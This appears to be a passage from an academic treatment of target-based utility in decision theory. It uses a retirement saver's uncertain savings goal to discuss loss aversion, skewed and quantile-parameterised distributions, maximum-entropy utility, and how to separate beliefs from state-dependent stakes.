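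For very large changes, Kahneman and Tversky's definition of loss aversion requires the reference point r to have a better than even chance of meeting the goal. Falling from r to the bottom of the distribution reduces value by G(r), and rising to the top increases it by 1 − G(r), so the loss is larger than the gain only if G(r) > 1/2.

Wakker and Köbberling's *An index of Loss Aversion* deals with the other extreme, tiny changes. It proposes an index that separates loss aversion from the curvature of the utility function u and the weighting of probabilities. Abdellaoui and colleagues report the index as the slope of u just below the reference point divided by its slope just above. Any value other than 1 means that u has a kink, a sudden change of slope, at that point.

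Since the slope of u is the target's density, the index is

g(just below r) / g(just above r)

If a density has no jumps, this ratio is 1 at every reference point. The normal, logistic and lognormal therefore have no loss aversion in this sense, and neither does the skew-normal strictly between its two extremes. A sharp peak does not create loss aversion either. The Subbotin density with k = 1 comes to a point at its centre, but it approaches the same height from both sides, so u has no kink there.

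The difference shows up in small bets. Suppose the saver has 500,000 euros and her target is lognormal, with a median of 500,000 euros and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. She would risk losing 1,000 euros on a coin toss if she could win at least about 1,002 euros. With a kink index of 2, she would want about 2,000 euros.

*Two-piece* densities, which join halves of two different curves, look like the natural remedy. *The Two-Piece Normal, Binormal, or Double Gaussian Distribution* (Wallis, 2014) traces the normal version to Gustav Fechner's posthumous book of 1897. The Bank of England made it well known a century later by using it for inflation forecasts. The two-piece normal has spread σ₁ below the mode and σ₂ above it, and its halves are scaled to meet at the same height, so the probability that the target lies below the mode is σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂).

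This distribution has no kink either, because its two halves meet at the mode. It does produce loss aversion for larger changes from the mode if σ₁ is greater than σ₂, which gives the distribution a negative skew.

Getting a kink requires leaving out the scaling and giving each half a probability of one half. Francis Galton joined two normal curves in this way in the 1890s and called the method "extremely rude and scarcely defensible". Wallis points out that Galton's curve is discontinuous. The index depends on this jump, though a statistician would consider it a fault. The height of each half is inversely proportional to its spread, so the index is σ₂/σ₁, and loss aversion requires the wider half to be above the reference point.

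The table puts the join at 500 and shows the value lost from a fall divided by the value gained from an equal rise.

| Size of the change | Halves meet, spread 150 below and 75 above | Halves don't meet, spread 75 below and 150 above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| 200 | 1.65 | 1.21 |

The two targets have opposite skews, and both imply loss aversion in Kahneman and Tversky's sense. As the stakes rise, loss aversion grows from nothing towards 2 under the first target and fades from 2 under the second. To choose between them, an analyst needs to know how the saver reacts to both small and large changes.

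The halves can also come from other distributions. *An objective non-local prior for skew-symmetric models* (2026) studies continuous two-piece versions of the normal, the logistic and the hyperbolic secant, and observes that the skewness parameter changes only the scale and the probability on each side of the mode, so the mode and the weight of the tails stay the same. These families are easier to discuss with a saver than the skew-normal because she can consider the most likely target and the spread on each side one at a time. Logistic halves also keep her risk aversion bounded.

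A jump in the density is an odd belief about a goal. With an index of 2 at 500, the saver must think her target twice as likely to lie in the last thousand euros below 500 as in the first thousand above it. She might have a reason, such as a rule that caps care charges at that level for most people. A quoted price would have a stronger effect, because a positive probability of needing exactly 500 makes u itself jump there. Falling one euro short would then reduce her chance of meeting the goal by that whole probability. If she has no such reason and still turns down small favourable bets, her caution probably comes from something other than her uncertainty about the goal.

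## How far a few answers determine the curve

A saver will tolerate only a few questions, and many curves can pass through the few points her answers provide. Suppose she gives quartiles of 433, 500 and 567 thousand euros, and her adviser treats 200 and 800 thousand as the lowest and highest possible targets, a little beyond the bounds she gave. Her value function u then has five known values: 0 at 200, 0.25 at 433, 0.5 at 500, 0.75 at 567 and 1 at 800. Between these points, the adviser knows only that u never falls.

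### Bounds from three quartiles

Option A pays 520 for sure, which lies between the median and the upper quartile, so u(520) can be anything from 0.5 to 0.75. Option B pays 400 or 700 with equal chances. Since u(400) is between 0 and 0.25 and u(700) is between 0.75 and 1, B's success probability is between 0.375 and 0.625. The three sums lie in different quarters of the distribution, so any combination of these values is possible. A's success probability minus B's can therefore be anywhere from −0.125 to 0.375, so the answers don't determine which option ranks higher.

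B leads by 0.125 if her target is never between 500 and 520, never above 700, and has a 25% chance of being 400 or less. A leads by 0.375 if the target has a 25% chance of being between 500 and 520 and is never below 400 or between 567 and 700. These would be strange beliefs, but her three answers don't rule them out.

Adding quantiles narrows the bounds slowly. Quantiles that divide the distribution into k equally likely parts determine any option's success probability to within 1/k. Under the normal curve with mean 500 and standard deviation 100, A leads by only 0.011, and the adviser could need about 175 quantiles to be sure of a lead that small. She could instead find out which option leads by asking for just three probabilities, at 400, 520 and 700.

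The quartiles constrain risk aversion even less, because it depends on how the density slopes between the known points. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) illustrates this with a normal distribution, a Student's t and a Cauchy (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) that share the same quartiles. If the adviser drops the outer bounds and fits a Cauchy to the saver's answers, A leads B by five percentage points instead of one. Her absolute risk aversion at 700 is then 0.009 per thousand euros, compared with 0.020 under the normal.

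### A single peak and one more question

The adviser can rule out the strangest beliefs by assuming that the density rises to a single peak and then falls, perhaps with flat stretches. This assumption raises the lower bound on u(520) from 0.5 to 0.575. If the range from 500 to 520 held less than its proportional share of the third quarter, the density would dip there and rise again, making two peaks. There would also be two peaks if u(520) exceeded 0.700, because the density just above 520 would then be lower than the average density above 567.

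| What the adviser knows | A's score | B's score | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartiles | 0.500 to 0.750 | 0.375 to 0.625 | −0.125 to 0.375 |
| Quartiles and a single peak | 0.575 to 0.700 | 0.446 to 0.607 | −0.033 to 0.190 |
| Quartiles and u(520) = 0.579 | 0.579 | 0.375 to 0.625 | −0.046 to 0.204 |
| Quartiles, a single peak and u(520) = 0.579 | 0.579 | 0.510 to 0.607 | −0.028 to 0.069 |

In the second row, no single density gives A its highest score and B its lowest, so A can lead by at most 0.190, not 0.254. Assuming the density is also symmetric around 500 would not settle the ranking either, because B could still lead by about 0.02.

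If the adviser can ask only one more question, it should be about 520, because A's score depends entirely on u(520), while u(400) and u(700) each count for half of B's. An answer about 520 would halve the width of the interval for A minus B, from 0.5 to 0.25, while an answer about 400 or 700 would cut it only to 0.375. If she had given 520 a chance above 62.5%, A would have scored higher than B whatever the shape of the curve.

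The saver's actual answer of 57.9% doesn't settle whether A or B ranks higher, so the adviser has to ask about 400 and 700 as well. The adviser can mix these sums with others so that the saver doesn't guess what the investments pay. Even then, people round their answers. If each answer is accurate only to the nearest five percentage points, the difference between A and B could be wrong by up to five points, several times the lead the adviser is trying to detect.

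### The maximum-entropy curve

An adviser who can't ask any more questions may still want one curve to work with. Abbas (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Utility*, proposes choosing the most evenly spread density that agrees with the answers. He measures spread by *entropy*, which for a density g is

−∫ g(x) ln g(x) dx

The physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced the maximum entropy rule in 1957 for assigning probabilities from incomplete information. Abbas applies it to the slope of a value function that runs from 0 to 1, which he calls a utility density. If an analyst knows only how someone ranks five towns, the rule gives the towns equally spaced values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If the analyst knows only the range of a sum of money, the rule gives a straight line, which implies that the person is risk neutral.

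Further information enters as averages. Suppose the analyst knows the average of some functions h₁ to hₙ under the density. The density with the most entropy then has the form

g(x) = exp(−1 − α₀ − α₁h₁(x) − … − αₙhₙ(x))

where the constants α make the averages come out right. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the absolute risk aversion:

−g′(x)/g(x) = α₁h₁′(x) + … + αₙhₙ′(x)

Knowing the mean of a positive quantity leads to an exponential density, and knowing both the mean and the variance of an unbounded quantity leads to a normal density. Knowing a quantile also means knowing an average, that of a function equal to 1 up to the quantile and 0 beyond it. This function is flat except at the quantile, so it adds nothing to risk aversion between the known points. When only quantiles are known, the density is therefore a step function and u is piecewise linear.

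For the saver, u(520) is 0.5 plus 20/67 of 0.25, which is 0.575. The same interpolation gives 0.215 at 400 and 0.893 at 700, so B scores 0.554 and the adviser recommends A.

Abbas calls this assignment "unbiased" because it adds no preference that the answers don't support. Among exponential value functions on a fixed range, a risk-averse curve and its risk-seeking mirror image have equal entropy, and the straight line between them has more. But an even spread is itself an assumption, and it affects the result in his own example. Kim, who is planning a party, has utilities of 0.67 for 50 dollars and 0.95 for 90, and her true value function is exponential. A coin toss between those sums is worth 70 dollars on the straight line between her answers, but about 67 on an exponential curve through them.

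The straight lines also put a kink in the curve at each quantile the adviser asked for. At 567, the saver's density falls to less than a third of its height just below that point, so an analyst would find a loss aversion index of about 3.5 there. If the adviser had asked for tertiles, the kinks would be at 457 and 543 instead.

The saver's choice also depends on the outer bounds, which she may have given less thought than the quartiles. With a range from 300 to 700, the rule gives B a score of 0.594, which puts it ahead of A.

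The result also depends on the scale of the outcomes. Changing euros to thousands of euros doesn't affect it. *Utility function estimation* (Dionisio, Reis and Coelho, 2008) notes that a change of unit adds the same constant to the entropy of every density. Changing to logarithms does alter the comparison. Suppose the adviser knows only the range from 200 to 800. Spreading the target evenly over euros makes a coin toss between 200 and 800 worth a sure 500, while spreading it evenly over logarithms makes the toss worth only 400. The saver's beliefs are the same in both cases, and the rule doesn't determine which scale is right. With the quartiles included, the choice of scale matters less, and switching to logarithms reduces A's lead only from 2.1 percentage points to 1.4.

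Abbas's more general rule makes this assumption explicit. The analyst picks a reference density and looks for the closest density to it that fits the answers, with closeness measured by *cross-entropy*. Maximum entropy is the special case in which the reference is uniform over the chosen scale. The saver's adviser could instead use a bell curve based on what similar households spend, if such figures exist.

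### The skewness parameter near zero

Choosing a family with few parameters is another way to fill the gaps. Bordley and colleagues recommended the skew-normal, whose parameter δ controls the skew and, through it, whether losses from the mode outweigh gains. The skewness coefficient is

γ = ((4 − π)/2) × (δ√(2/π))³ / (1 − 2δ²/π)^(3/2)

A δ of 0.5 gives a skewness coefficient of only about 0.035, far less than half the maximum of about 0.995. The coefficient is 0.18 at a δ of 0.75 and 0.47 at 0.9. When δ is near zero, the coefficient is proportional to the cube of δ, so halving δ divides the skewness by eight.

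The cube comes from how the distribution combines a normal part with a one-sided part, whose weight is δ. A small δ mainly moves the mean, by an amount proportional to δ, and a slightly different location ξ would do the same. It also reduces the variance by an amount proportional to δ², which a slightly larger scale ω would offset. The remaining effect, a change of shape proportional to δ³, is the only one that the other parameters can't imitate.

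For a target with a standard deviation of 100,000 euros, raising δ from 0 to 0.5 puts the upper quartile only about 500 euros further from the median than the lower quartile is. If the saver rounds to the nearest thousand, her answers of 433,000, 500,000 and 567,000 euros are consistent with any δ from roughly −0.7 to 0.7, so they can't be used to tell even which way the distribution is skewed.

This uncertainty has little effect on her choice. With the median and spread held fixed, every δ in that interval keeps u within one percentage point of the normal curve, and A stays ahead of B. It is risky, however, to interpret δ itself, for instance by reporting that she is loss averse because the fitted value is −0.4.

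### Fitting a sample and fitting judgements

Statisticians met the same difficulty when they fitted the skew-normal to random samples. They use the *Fisher information matrix*, calculated from each parameter's score, to measure how much information a sample contains about the parameters. The *score* is the rate at which an observation's log-likelihood changes with that parameter. *Gauss and the identity function* (2020) gives the scores at zero skew, where those for location and skewness are both proportional to x − μ, the observation's distance from the centre. The data therefore can't distinguish a small change in location from a small change in skewness, so the matrix is singular, with rank 2 instead of 3.

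Hallin and Ley (2012), in *Skew-symmetric distributions and Fisher information*, explain how much this reduces precision. Estimation errors usually shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many observations halve them. For the skew-normal's shape parameter at zero, errors shrink in proportion to 1/n^(1/6), so halving them takes 64 times as many. The sixth root arises because a sample's skewness coefficient has a standard error of about √(6/n), and recovering δ from it means taking a cube root. Just reducing that standard error to 0.035, the skewness at δ = 0.5, takes about 4,800 observations.

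Adelchi Azzalini proposed a remedy in the 1985 paper that introduced the skew-normal. His *centred parametrisation* describes the distribution by its mean, standard deviation and skewness coefficient, all of which an analyst can estimate at the usual rate. Azzalini and Arellano-Valle (2012), in *Maximum penalized likelihood estimation for skew-normal and skew-t distributions*, conclude that the singularity is only a problem of parametrisation. That is true for the curve, but an analyst who converts back to δ has to take the cube root again, and a skewness of 0 give or take 0.05 becomes a δ anywhere between −0.55 and 0.55.

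A second problem is that the best-fitting δ can be exactly 1 or −1, and changing parameters doesn't prevent this. Azzalini and Arellano-Valle illustrate it with a sample that Azzalini and Capitanio had presented in 1999, 50 values from a skew-normal with δ of about 0.98. The sample's skewness was 0.902, well inside the permitted range, yet the likelihood was highest at δ = 1, where the distribution has no values below ξ. Their solution in the 2012 paper is to subtract a penalty that grows without limit as δ approaches either end. *On cross-validated estimation of skew normal model* (2024) follows them in using such a penalty.

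The 1/n^(1/6) rate doesn't apply to the saver's quartiles, because she has one target and has never seen draws from its distribution, so there is no sample size n to increase. If her three answers were exact, they could determine all three parameters. But her errors come from rounding, anchoring and overconfidence, and asking for more quantiles won't average out these errors if the same anchor has shifted all her answers. A small skew is still nearly equivalent to a small shift in her case.

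Quantile fits can also end up at the boundary. Suppose a second saver worries about care costs and gives quartiles of 450, 500 and 580. Her upper quartile is 1.6 times as far from the median as her lower one, and a skew-normal can't make this ratio larger than about 1.34. The least-squares fit is therefore at δ = 1, with ξ at about 398. This fit gives every sum below 398 no chance of being enough, although she never said so.

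### Families built from quantiles

Such misfits are common. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, observe that analysts often collect three quantiles, then fit a normal or lognormal distribution, which has only two parameters. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025), a review of elicitation for clinical trials, found that researchers often seemed to keep a poorly fitting distribution for mathematical convenience, and that only one publication compared several distributions.

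*Quantile-parameterised* families avoid this by using the answers themselves to define the curve. The analyst works with the quantile function Q(p), which gives the sum that has probability p of being enough. The best known is the metalog, which Keelin (2016), in *The Metalog Distributions*, designed to fit a wide range of shapes. With three terms it is

Q(p) = a₁ + a₂ ln(p/(1 − p)) + a₃(p − 0.5) ln(p/(1 − p))

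The first two terms give a logistic distribution, and the third adds skew. The formula is linear in its coefficients, so they are easy to find from known quantiles, as Khokhlov (2021) points out in *Conditional Value at Risk and Partial Moments for the Metalog Distributions*. The second saver's quartiles give three linear equations, whose solution is a₁ = 500, a₂ = 59.2 and a₃ = 54.6. An analyst should check which version of the formula the software uses, because the third term in *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model* (2025) is a₃(p − 0.5), which is symmetric and can't represent skew.

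Roger Myerson's family, which Perepolkin and colleagues describe as one of the earliest examples, transforms a normal distribution instead. If U and L are the distances from the median to the upper and lower quartiles, and β = U/L, then

Q(p) = median + U(β^κ − 1)/(β − 1)

where κ is the standard normal quantile of p divided by 0.674, its value at the upper quartile. When β = 1, this becomes the normal distribution. The *shifted log-logistic*, which *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) recommends for combining experts' answers, has the same form with a logistic quantile in place of the normal one.

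The table applies these families to the second saver's answers.

| Family | Matches 450, 500 and 580? | Chance that 400 is enough | A minus B | Absolute risk aversion for very large sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-normal, δ = 1 | No | 1% | 0.085 | Keeps rising |
| Myerson | Yes | 2% | 0.115 | Falls more slowly than 1/x |
| Shifted log-logistic | Yes | 4% | 0.115 | Falls in proportion to 1/x |
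| Metalog | Yes | 5% | 0.092 | Levels off at about 0.012 |

A is better by a clear margin under all four, so her adviser can recommend it without choosing between them. They differ for very large sums, so an adviser whose client faces such sums still has to ask about the upper tail.

Some metalog coefficients make Q(p) fall as p rises, so they don't give a valid distribution. For the three-term metalog fitted to quartiles, this happens when one quartile is more than about 2.4 times as far from the median as the other. More terms allow more shapes, and a metalog with as many terms as there are answers passes through every answer, though the result may not be a valid distribution.

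A curve that fits the answers exactly also fits any errors in them. *Modelplasticity and Abductive Decision Making* (2022) warns against treating an expert's quantiles as a "gold standard", since they are a preliminary guess. Its method starts from a simple distribution, such as a normal, and adjusts it with a penalty on complexity. This caution matters more for a goal than for an ordinary forecast, because bending the curve through one misjudged quantile may make a risk-averse saver appear risk-seeking over a range of a few thousand euros.

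## Separating belief about the goal from the value of meeting it

The saver's goal distribution is her value function only if she cares only about meeting the target and values meeting it equally wherever it lies. Her declaration gives only the probability of each target level, so it can't show whether either condition holds. Her choices between investments don't show this either, because too many explanations fit them.

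### Choices cannot show that there is a goal

Anyone whose choices satisfy Savage's axioms behaves as if she maximises expected utility, and equally as if she maximises her chance of meeting an independent target. LiCalzi starts from a rule that gives every outcome x a weight W(x) and ranks options by their average weight. He notes that the theorem guaranteeing such weights does not specify how to interpret them. An analyst can read W(x) as the utility of x or as the chance that x meets the target. Both readings predict the same choices, so no choice can prove either wrong.

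This makes the phrase "implicit target" ambiguous. It may mean that the agent has a threshold in mind, or at least beliefs about one, that she has never stated. The target would then be a fact about her psychology. She could report it or be mistaken about it, and rent figures could change her mind. But "her implicit target" may also be another name for her value function. A person with square-root utility has an implicit target in this sense because a random number generator could produce one with the right distribution, even though she would be unable to say what it was if asked.

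The equivalence theorems support only the weaker reading. Castagnoli and LiCalzi (2005), in *Benchmarking real-valued acts*, describe an investor called Julia, who is also saving for retirement. How much she needs depends on matters such as her health, which they call "covert" states because their model doesn't start with a list of them. They derive both the states and the target from her choices between investments. Since they can learn nothing substantial about the covert states from those choices, they define each state as an amount of money she might need, and they concede that she "might have a different covert state space in mind".

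Other kinds of choice reveal more. Suppose the saver, with her original normally distributed target, is choosing between A, the sure 520, and B, the coin toss between 400 and 700. Someone offers to tell her beforehand exactly how much she will need. She would then take A if the target was 520 or less and B if it was higher, which would raise her chance of success from 58% to 78%, so she should be willing to pay for the information. A person with the same value function but no goal would pay nothing, because the information would be irrelevant to her.

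Her payment for a rent forecast would show that the value of her wealth depends on facts beyond the wealth itself, but it would not prove that she has a threshold. Someone without a threshold might also pay for the forecast if she gets less enjoyment from money when rents are high.

The saver began with an explicit goal, but the adviser still has to infer her value function. That inference requires an assumption about what happens when she misses the goal.

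### When near misses count

Let v(x, t) be the value to her of ending up with x when the target turns out to be t. If the target is independent of her options, the value of x is the average over all the targets she might have:

u(x) = ∫ v(x, t) dG(t)

If v is 1 whenever x reaches t and 0 otherwise, the integral is G(x), which gives the earlier result. With the same G, any other v gives a different u. If v(x, t) = x, for example, she is risk neutral whatever G she has declared.

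A more realistic saver might mind how far she falls short, because each missing thousand means a smaller flat or fewer visits to her family. Her v is then minus the shortfall, t − x when x is below t and zero otherwise. An extra euro reduces the shortfall by one euro if x is not enough, and does nothing if it is. The slope of u is therefore the probability that x is not enough:

u′(x) = 1 − G(x)

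This slope can only fall as x rises, so u is concave for every G whose expected shortfalls are finite. A goal distribution with a single peak no longer gives an S-shaped value function, and the saver never seeks risk.

The difference matters for her investments if her target has a standard deviation of 200. Option C is the normally distributed investment with a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 150.

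| Option | Success probability | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.540 | 70 |
| B | 0.575 | 78 |
| C | 0.579 | 77 |

A has the lowest success probability but the smallest expected shortfall, so it moves from last place to first if she minds the shortfall. B's low outcome raises its expected shortfall. With 400 she would be about 140 short on average, counting the cases where 400 is enough as zero, while with 700 she would be only about 17 short. B's certainty equivalent is 538 if she cares only about success and 503 if she minds the shortfall.

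Most people probably care about both meeting a target and how far they fall short of it. Suppose meeting the target is worth one unit to her and every 100,000 euros of shortfall subtracts c units. B ranks above A if c is below about 0.44, and below A if c is higher. At 0.44 her value function is still S-shaped, but it turns from convex to concave at about 323 instead of 500. The adviser cannot infer c from her goal distribution.

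She might also give partial credit for coming close. If the credit follows a cumulative normal curve with a standard deviation of 60, an outcome 60 below the target earns 16% of the full value, one exactly on target earns 50% and one 60 above it earns 84%. Averaging these credits over her target has the same effect as adding independent noise to the target. If she declares a standard deviation of 100, her value function is a normal distribution function with a standard deviation of √(100² + 60²), or about 117. B then scores higher than A, by 0.576 to 0.568, although A leads on the declared curve. She may have stated her uncertainty accurately, but an adviser who compared her choices with her declaration would probably conclude that she had been overconfident about her goal.

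An analyst who assumes that only meeting the goal matters can always find a target distribution that fits such choices. For the saver who cares only about the shortfall, this fictitious target has a density proportional to 1 − G(x). With outcomes between 200 and 800 and the wider goal distribution, the fictitious target's median is about 377. The analyst would report that she thinks 377 is as likely as not to be enough, although the figure she gives is 500.

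The obvious way to learn v is to fix the target and ask questions about gambles over outcomes on either side of it. Needing such questions is a drawback, since the method's main attraction was that it avoided them.

### When some goals matter more than others

Now suppose that only success counts, but that its value depends on where the target lies. The saver may need a lot of money because she is ill and requires care, in which case falling short would be terrible. Or she may need it because her chosen town has become fashionable, and then she could move somewhere else without much regret. Write s(t) for her *stake*, the value of meeting the target when it lies at t. The value function becomes

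u(x) = ∫ s(t) g(t) dt, taken over all targets up to x

Only the product s(t)g(t) appears in this formula, so doubling the stake at some level changes her choices in the same way as doubling the probability of that level and rescaling the rest.

For example, suppose a saver thinks her target is equally likely to be 450 or 550, and meeting it is worth 1 unit if it is 450 and 3 units if it is 550. Multiplying each probability by its value gives 0.5 and 1.5, which rescale to 25% and 75%. She therefore chooses like someone who cares equally about both targets but thinks 550 is three times as likely as 450. A and B each have a 50% chance of meeting her target, so they tie if only her beliefs count. Once value is included, A is worth 0.5 because it meets only the lower target, and B is worth 1 because it has a 50% chance of meeting whichever target she has.

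Stakes can take any positive values, so an analyst can infer almost nothing about her beliefs from her choices. For any density q that is positive wherever g is, the analyst can set the stake at t to q(t)/g(t) and conclude from her declaration that she will choose as if q were her goal distribution.

Small differences in stakes are enough to change her choice between A and B. If the target is normally distributed with standard deviation σ and the stake grows at a constant proportional rate k, the density multiplied by the stake is proportional to a normal density with the same spread and a mean higher by kσ². With a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100 (in thousands of euros), a stake that rises by 5% for every extra 100,000 euros of need moves the apparent mean to 505, which puts B slightly ahead of A. A 22% rise moves it to 520 and puts B ahead by four percentage points.

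The apparent attitude to risk changes as well. Replacing g by sg in the formula for absolute risk aversion gives

−g′(x)/g(x) − s′(x)/s(x)

so stakes that rise with the target make her look more willing to take risks. She might also find life worse in general when her target is high, whether or not she meets it. That has no effect on her choices, because it lowers the value of every option by the same amount.

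If the adviser only wants to predict her choices, he can use the product without separating it. He needs to separate it when he wants to combine her stakes with somebody else's probabilities. Suppose he inferred probabilities of 25% and 75% from her choices, and a housing economist now says the lower target has a 70% chance. If he just substitutes the economist's figures, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.5, so he recommends A. But with her stakes included, A is worth 0.7 and B 0.8.

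He would have avoided the mistake by updating. The economist's forecast changes even odds to 7 to 3. Multiplying the apparent odds of 1 to 3 by the same factor gives 7 to 9, which correctly puts B ahead. So an analyst who mistakes the product for a belief can still learn correctly from new evidence, as long as he uses it to update the old curve instead of discarding that curve.

### The same difficulty in Savage's theory

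Decision theorists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*, which arises whenever the value of a prize depends on which state of the world occurs. The economist Jacques Drèze explains the problem by noting that expected utility calculations always multiply probabilities and utility scales together. One reason he gives for separating them is that medical decisions arguably ought to use the doctor's probabilities and the patient's utilities.

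*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) works through a case from letters between Robert Aumann and Savage. A paralysed man may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he doesn't recover. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth three times as much to her when he is well and they can spend it together, the same indifference implies a 75% chance. Savage acknowledged in the letters that the problem was serious, but said he would live with it "until something better comes along".

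Two of Savage's axioms restrict how preferences vary across states, but they rule out only some of the ways the value of money can depend on the state. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, shows this with several versions of a Mr Smith, whose wife faces a dangerous operation. If her death would make him more cautious with money, or make him prefer having less of it, his bets violate an axiom, so an analyst can see that something is wrong. If her death would halve his enjoyment of every sum, his bets satisfy all the axioms, but the analyst concludes that he gives her a 67% chance of surviving when he actually gives her 50%. If her death would make money worthless to him, the analyst concludes that he is certain she will live.

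Both of those undetected cases have counterparts in retirement saving. If a saver would gain half as much from meeting a high target as from meeting a low one, she appears to think high targets are half as likely, relative to low ones, as she really does. A saver who thinks money couldn't help her in the worst illness appears to believe that illness is impossible.

A state-independent value function always exists when the axioms hold, and theorists usually select it. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, stresses that this choice is a convention and not something an observer could find in behaviour. The convention is also ambiguous, as an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), adapted here to the saver, shows. She is indifferent between winning a few euros if rents rise and winning the same amount if they don't, so an analyst who assumes that a euro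 is worth the same to her in both cases infers that she gives a rise a 50% chance. Now suppose a Swiss franc will buy two euros if rents rise and one euro if they don't. An analyst who pays her in francs, and assumes that a franc has a constant value, will infer a probability of 67%. Her preferences are the same, and the two assumptions are equally simple.

Bets on where the target will fall don't solve the saver's problem, because they reveal only the probability of each target multiplied by the value of winning money if that target occurs.

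### Ways to separate belief from value

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler proposed asking about *hypothetical preferences*. As Baccelli explains their theorem, the analyst first uses an agent's ordinary choices to find the product of probability and utility for each outcome in each state. He then asks her to compare lotteries over descriptions such as "50 dollars and the operation has succeeded", and he states all the probabilities himself. Her own beliefs don't affect these answers, so they show her utility in each state. Dividing the products by these utilities gives her beliefs.

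The saver with two possible targets could answer a simple version of this question. The adviser might say, "Imagine a 75% chance that you'll need 450 and a 25% chance that you'll need 550. Would you rather be sure of meeting the target only in the first case or only in the second?" If her stakes were 1 and 3, she would be indifferent, since 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3. The adviser could work out the ratio of her stakes from her indifference.

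The method assumes that a person's hypothetical preferences within each state match her real ones. Baccelli worries that some of the comparisons don't correspond to any possible choice. A person can choose between prospects given what she believes, but she can't choose between one prospect combined with one belief and another prospect combined with a different belief. He accepts this and concludes that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond choices. The saver's question is a milder case because both alternatives use the same imagined probabilities.

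Drèze instead relies on people's power to influence events, which economists call *moral hazard* because they usually meet it when insured people stop taking precautions. Suppose an exercise programme would reduce the saver's chance of having the high target from 50% to 30%. The adviser looks for a benefit that is worth the same to her with and without the programme. A grant that raises her chance of success by 30 percentage points if the target is 450 and by 10 points if it is 550 is worth 0.3 units in both cases, whereas a grant of 10 points at either target is worth more when the high target is more likely. If a benefit keeps its value when the probabilities change, it must be equally valuable in both states. So 30 points at the lower target are worth as much as 10 at the higher one, and the stakes are in the ratio 1 to 3.

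The adviser has to assume that the programme affects only the probabilities, not the stakes. That could easily be false, because a fitter woman may have more use for a comfortable retirement. The method also needs as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. Drèze illustrates this with a sailor crossing the Atlantic who may meet no storm, a storm that does minor damage, or a storm that breaks his mast. Taking on crew changes the odds between the two kinds of damage but has no effect on the weather. Tomorrow's forecast will change the odds of a storm. The sailor's probabilities and utilities can be identified from the two together, but not from either alone. Drèze admits that his conditions are unlikely to hold in most situations. A saver whose target could lie in any of ten bands would need ten independent sets of probabilities, and an exercise programme will not supply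 that many.

Dreze and Rustichini (2000), in *State-dependent utility and decision theory*, find that identification is only partial when the agent can't vary the probabilities in every direction, and they suggest using hypothetical preferences in that case. There is some dispute about whether identification requires such influence at all. Baccelli argues that it doesn't, and in a separate paper, Baccelli (2019), he finds that influence isn't sufficient in general either.

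News can serve the same purpose as influence. A rent forecast changes the saver's probabilities without any effort from her, and the adviser can again look for benefits whose value stays constant. Drèze's version assumes that the probability of each possible forecast is known from outside, for example from official statistics. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* combines news with actions in a more general framework, where a pattern in the agent's choices identifies bets that give the same utility in every state. Jay Lu's approach also uses information, but according to Tsakas it may require a large dataset, since it relies on random variation in choices under different kinds of information. Such data would be hard to collect for retirement decisions, because a person retires only once or twice.

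Tsakas proposes adding a *proxy*, a second uncertain quantity that the agent has no stake in once the original state is known. In his example, the paralysed man has an even chance of receiving an experimental drug or a placebo. If he recovers, his wife doesn't care which he took. Her bets on whether he took the drug, conditional on his recovery, therefore show her true beliefs, because money is worth the same to her either way.

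The saver's proxy could be next year's rent index. She accepts an official forecast that gives it a 60% chance of a sharp rise. Through bets that count only if her target turns out to be 550, she shows that she would then put the chance of a sharp rise at 80%. Similar bets for a target of 450 give 40%. If b is her probability for the higher target, then

0.8b + 0.4(1 − b) = 0.6

and b is 50%, even though she cares three times as much about the higher target. The index has to be correlated with her target, or the equation has no unique solution. She must also not care about it for any other reason, which would fail if she let out a flat. And someone has to establish afterwards what her target was in order to settle the bets, so the method suits a customer's published requirement better than a private aspiration.

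Tsakas compares the proxy to an instrumental variable in statistics. Both replace an implausible assumption with one that the analyst can choose for its plausibility. Each of these remedies needs an assumption about what stays the same when the probabilities change, so it seems right to judge them all by how plausible that assumption is.

In *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, Mononen proves that choices often identify both beliefs and utilities under general models of aversion to unknown probabilities, which depart from expected utility. This doesn't help with the saver, because an agent who maximises her chance of meeting an independent target is maximising expected utility.

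### Recovering the stake from a declaration and choices

The saver's declaration is itself evidence of the kind that choices lack. If she has stated her goal distribution sincerely, the adviser knows g. If only success counts, her choices give him the slope of u, which is proportional to s(t)g(t). Dividing one by the other gives her stake:

s(t) ∝ u′(t) / g(t)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we can infer only relative stakes. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a duality behind this, in which identifying beliefs is equivalent to identifying relative marginal utilities.

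For the saver with two targets, one standard gamble question is enough. The adviser asks what chance of getting 600, with 400 otherwise, would be as good to her as a sure 500. She answers 25%, so u rises by 0.25 between 400 and 500 and by 0.75 between 500 and 600. She has declared a 50% chance that the target lies in each interval. Dividing each rise by that probability gives 0.5 and 1.5, so the stakes are in the ratio 1 to 3.

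With a continuous target the division is much less reliable, because it magnifies errors in the tails. Suppose her stakes are constant and she acts on a normal target with a standard deviation of 109, but she is overconfident and declares 100. The adviser will calculate that her stakes at 200 and at 800 are each twice her stake at 500. He would do better to compare stakes over a few wide intervals near the middle of the distribution, and to treat any dramatic result at the edges as a sign that her declared distribution was too narrow.

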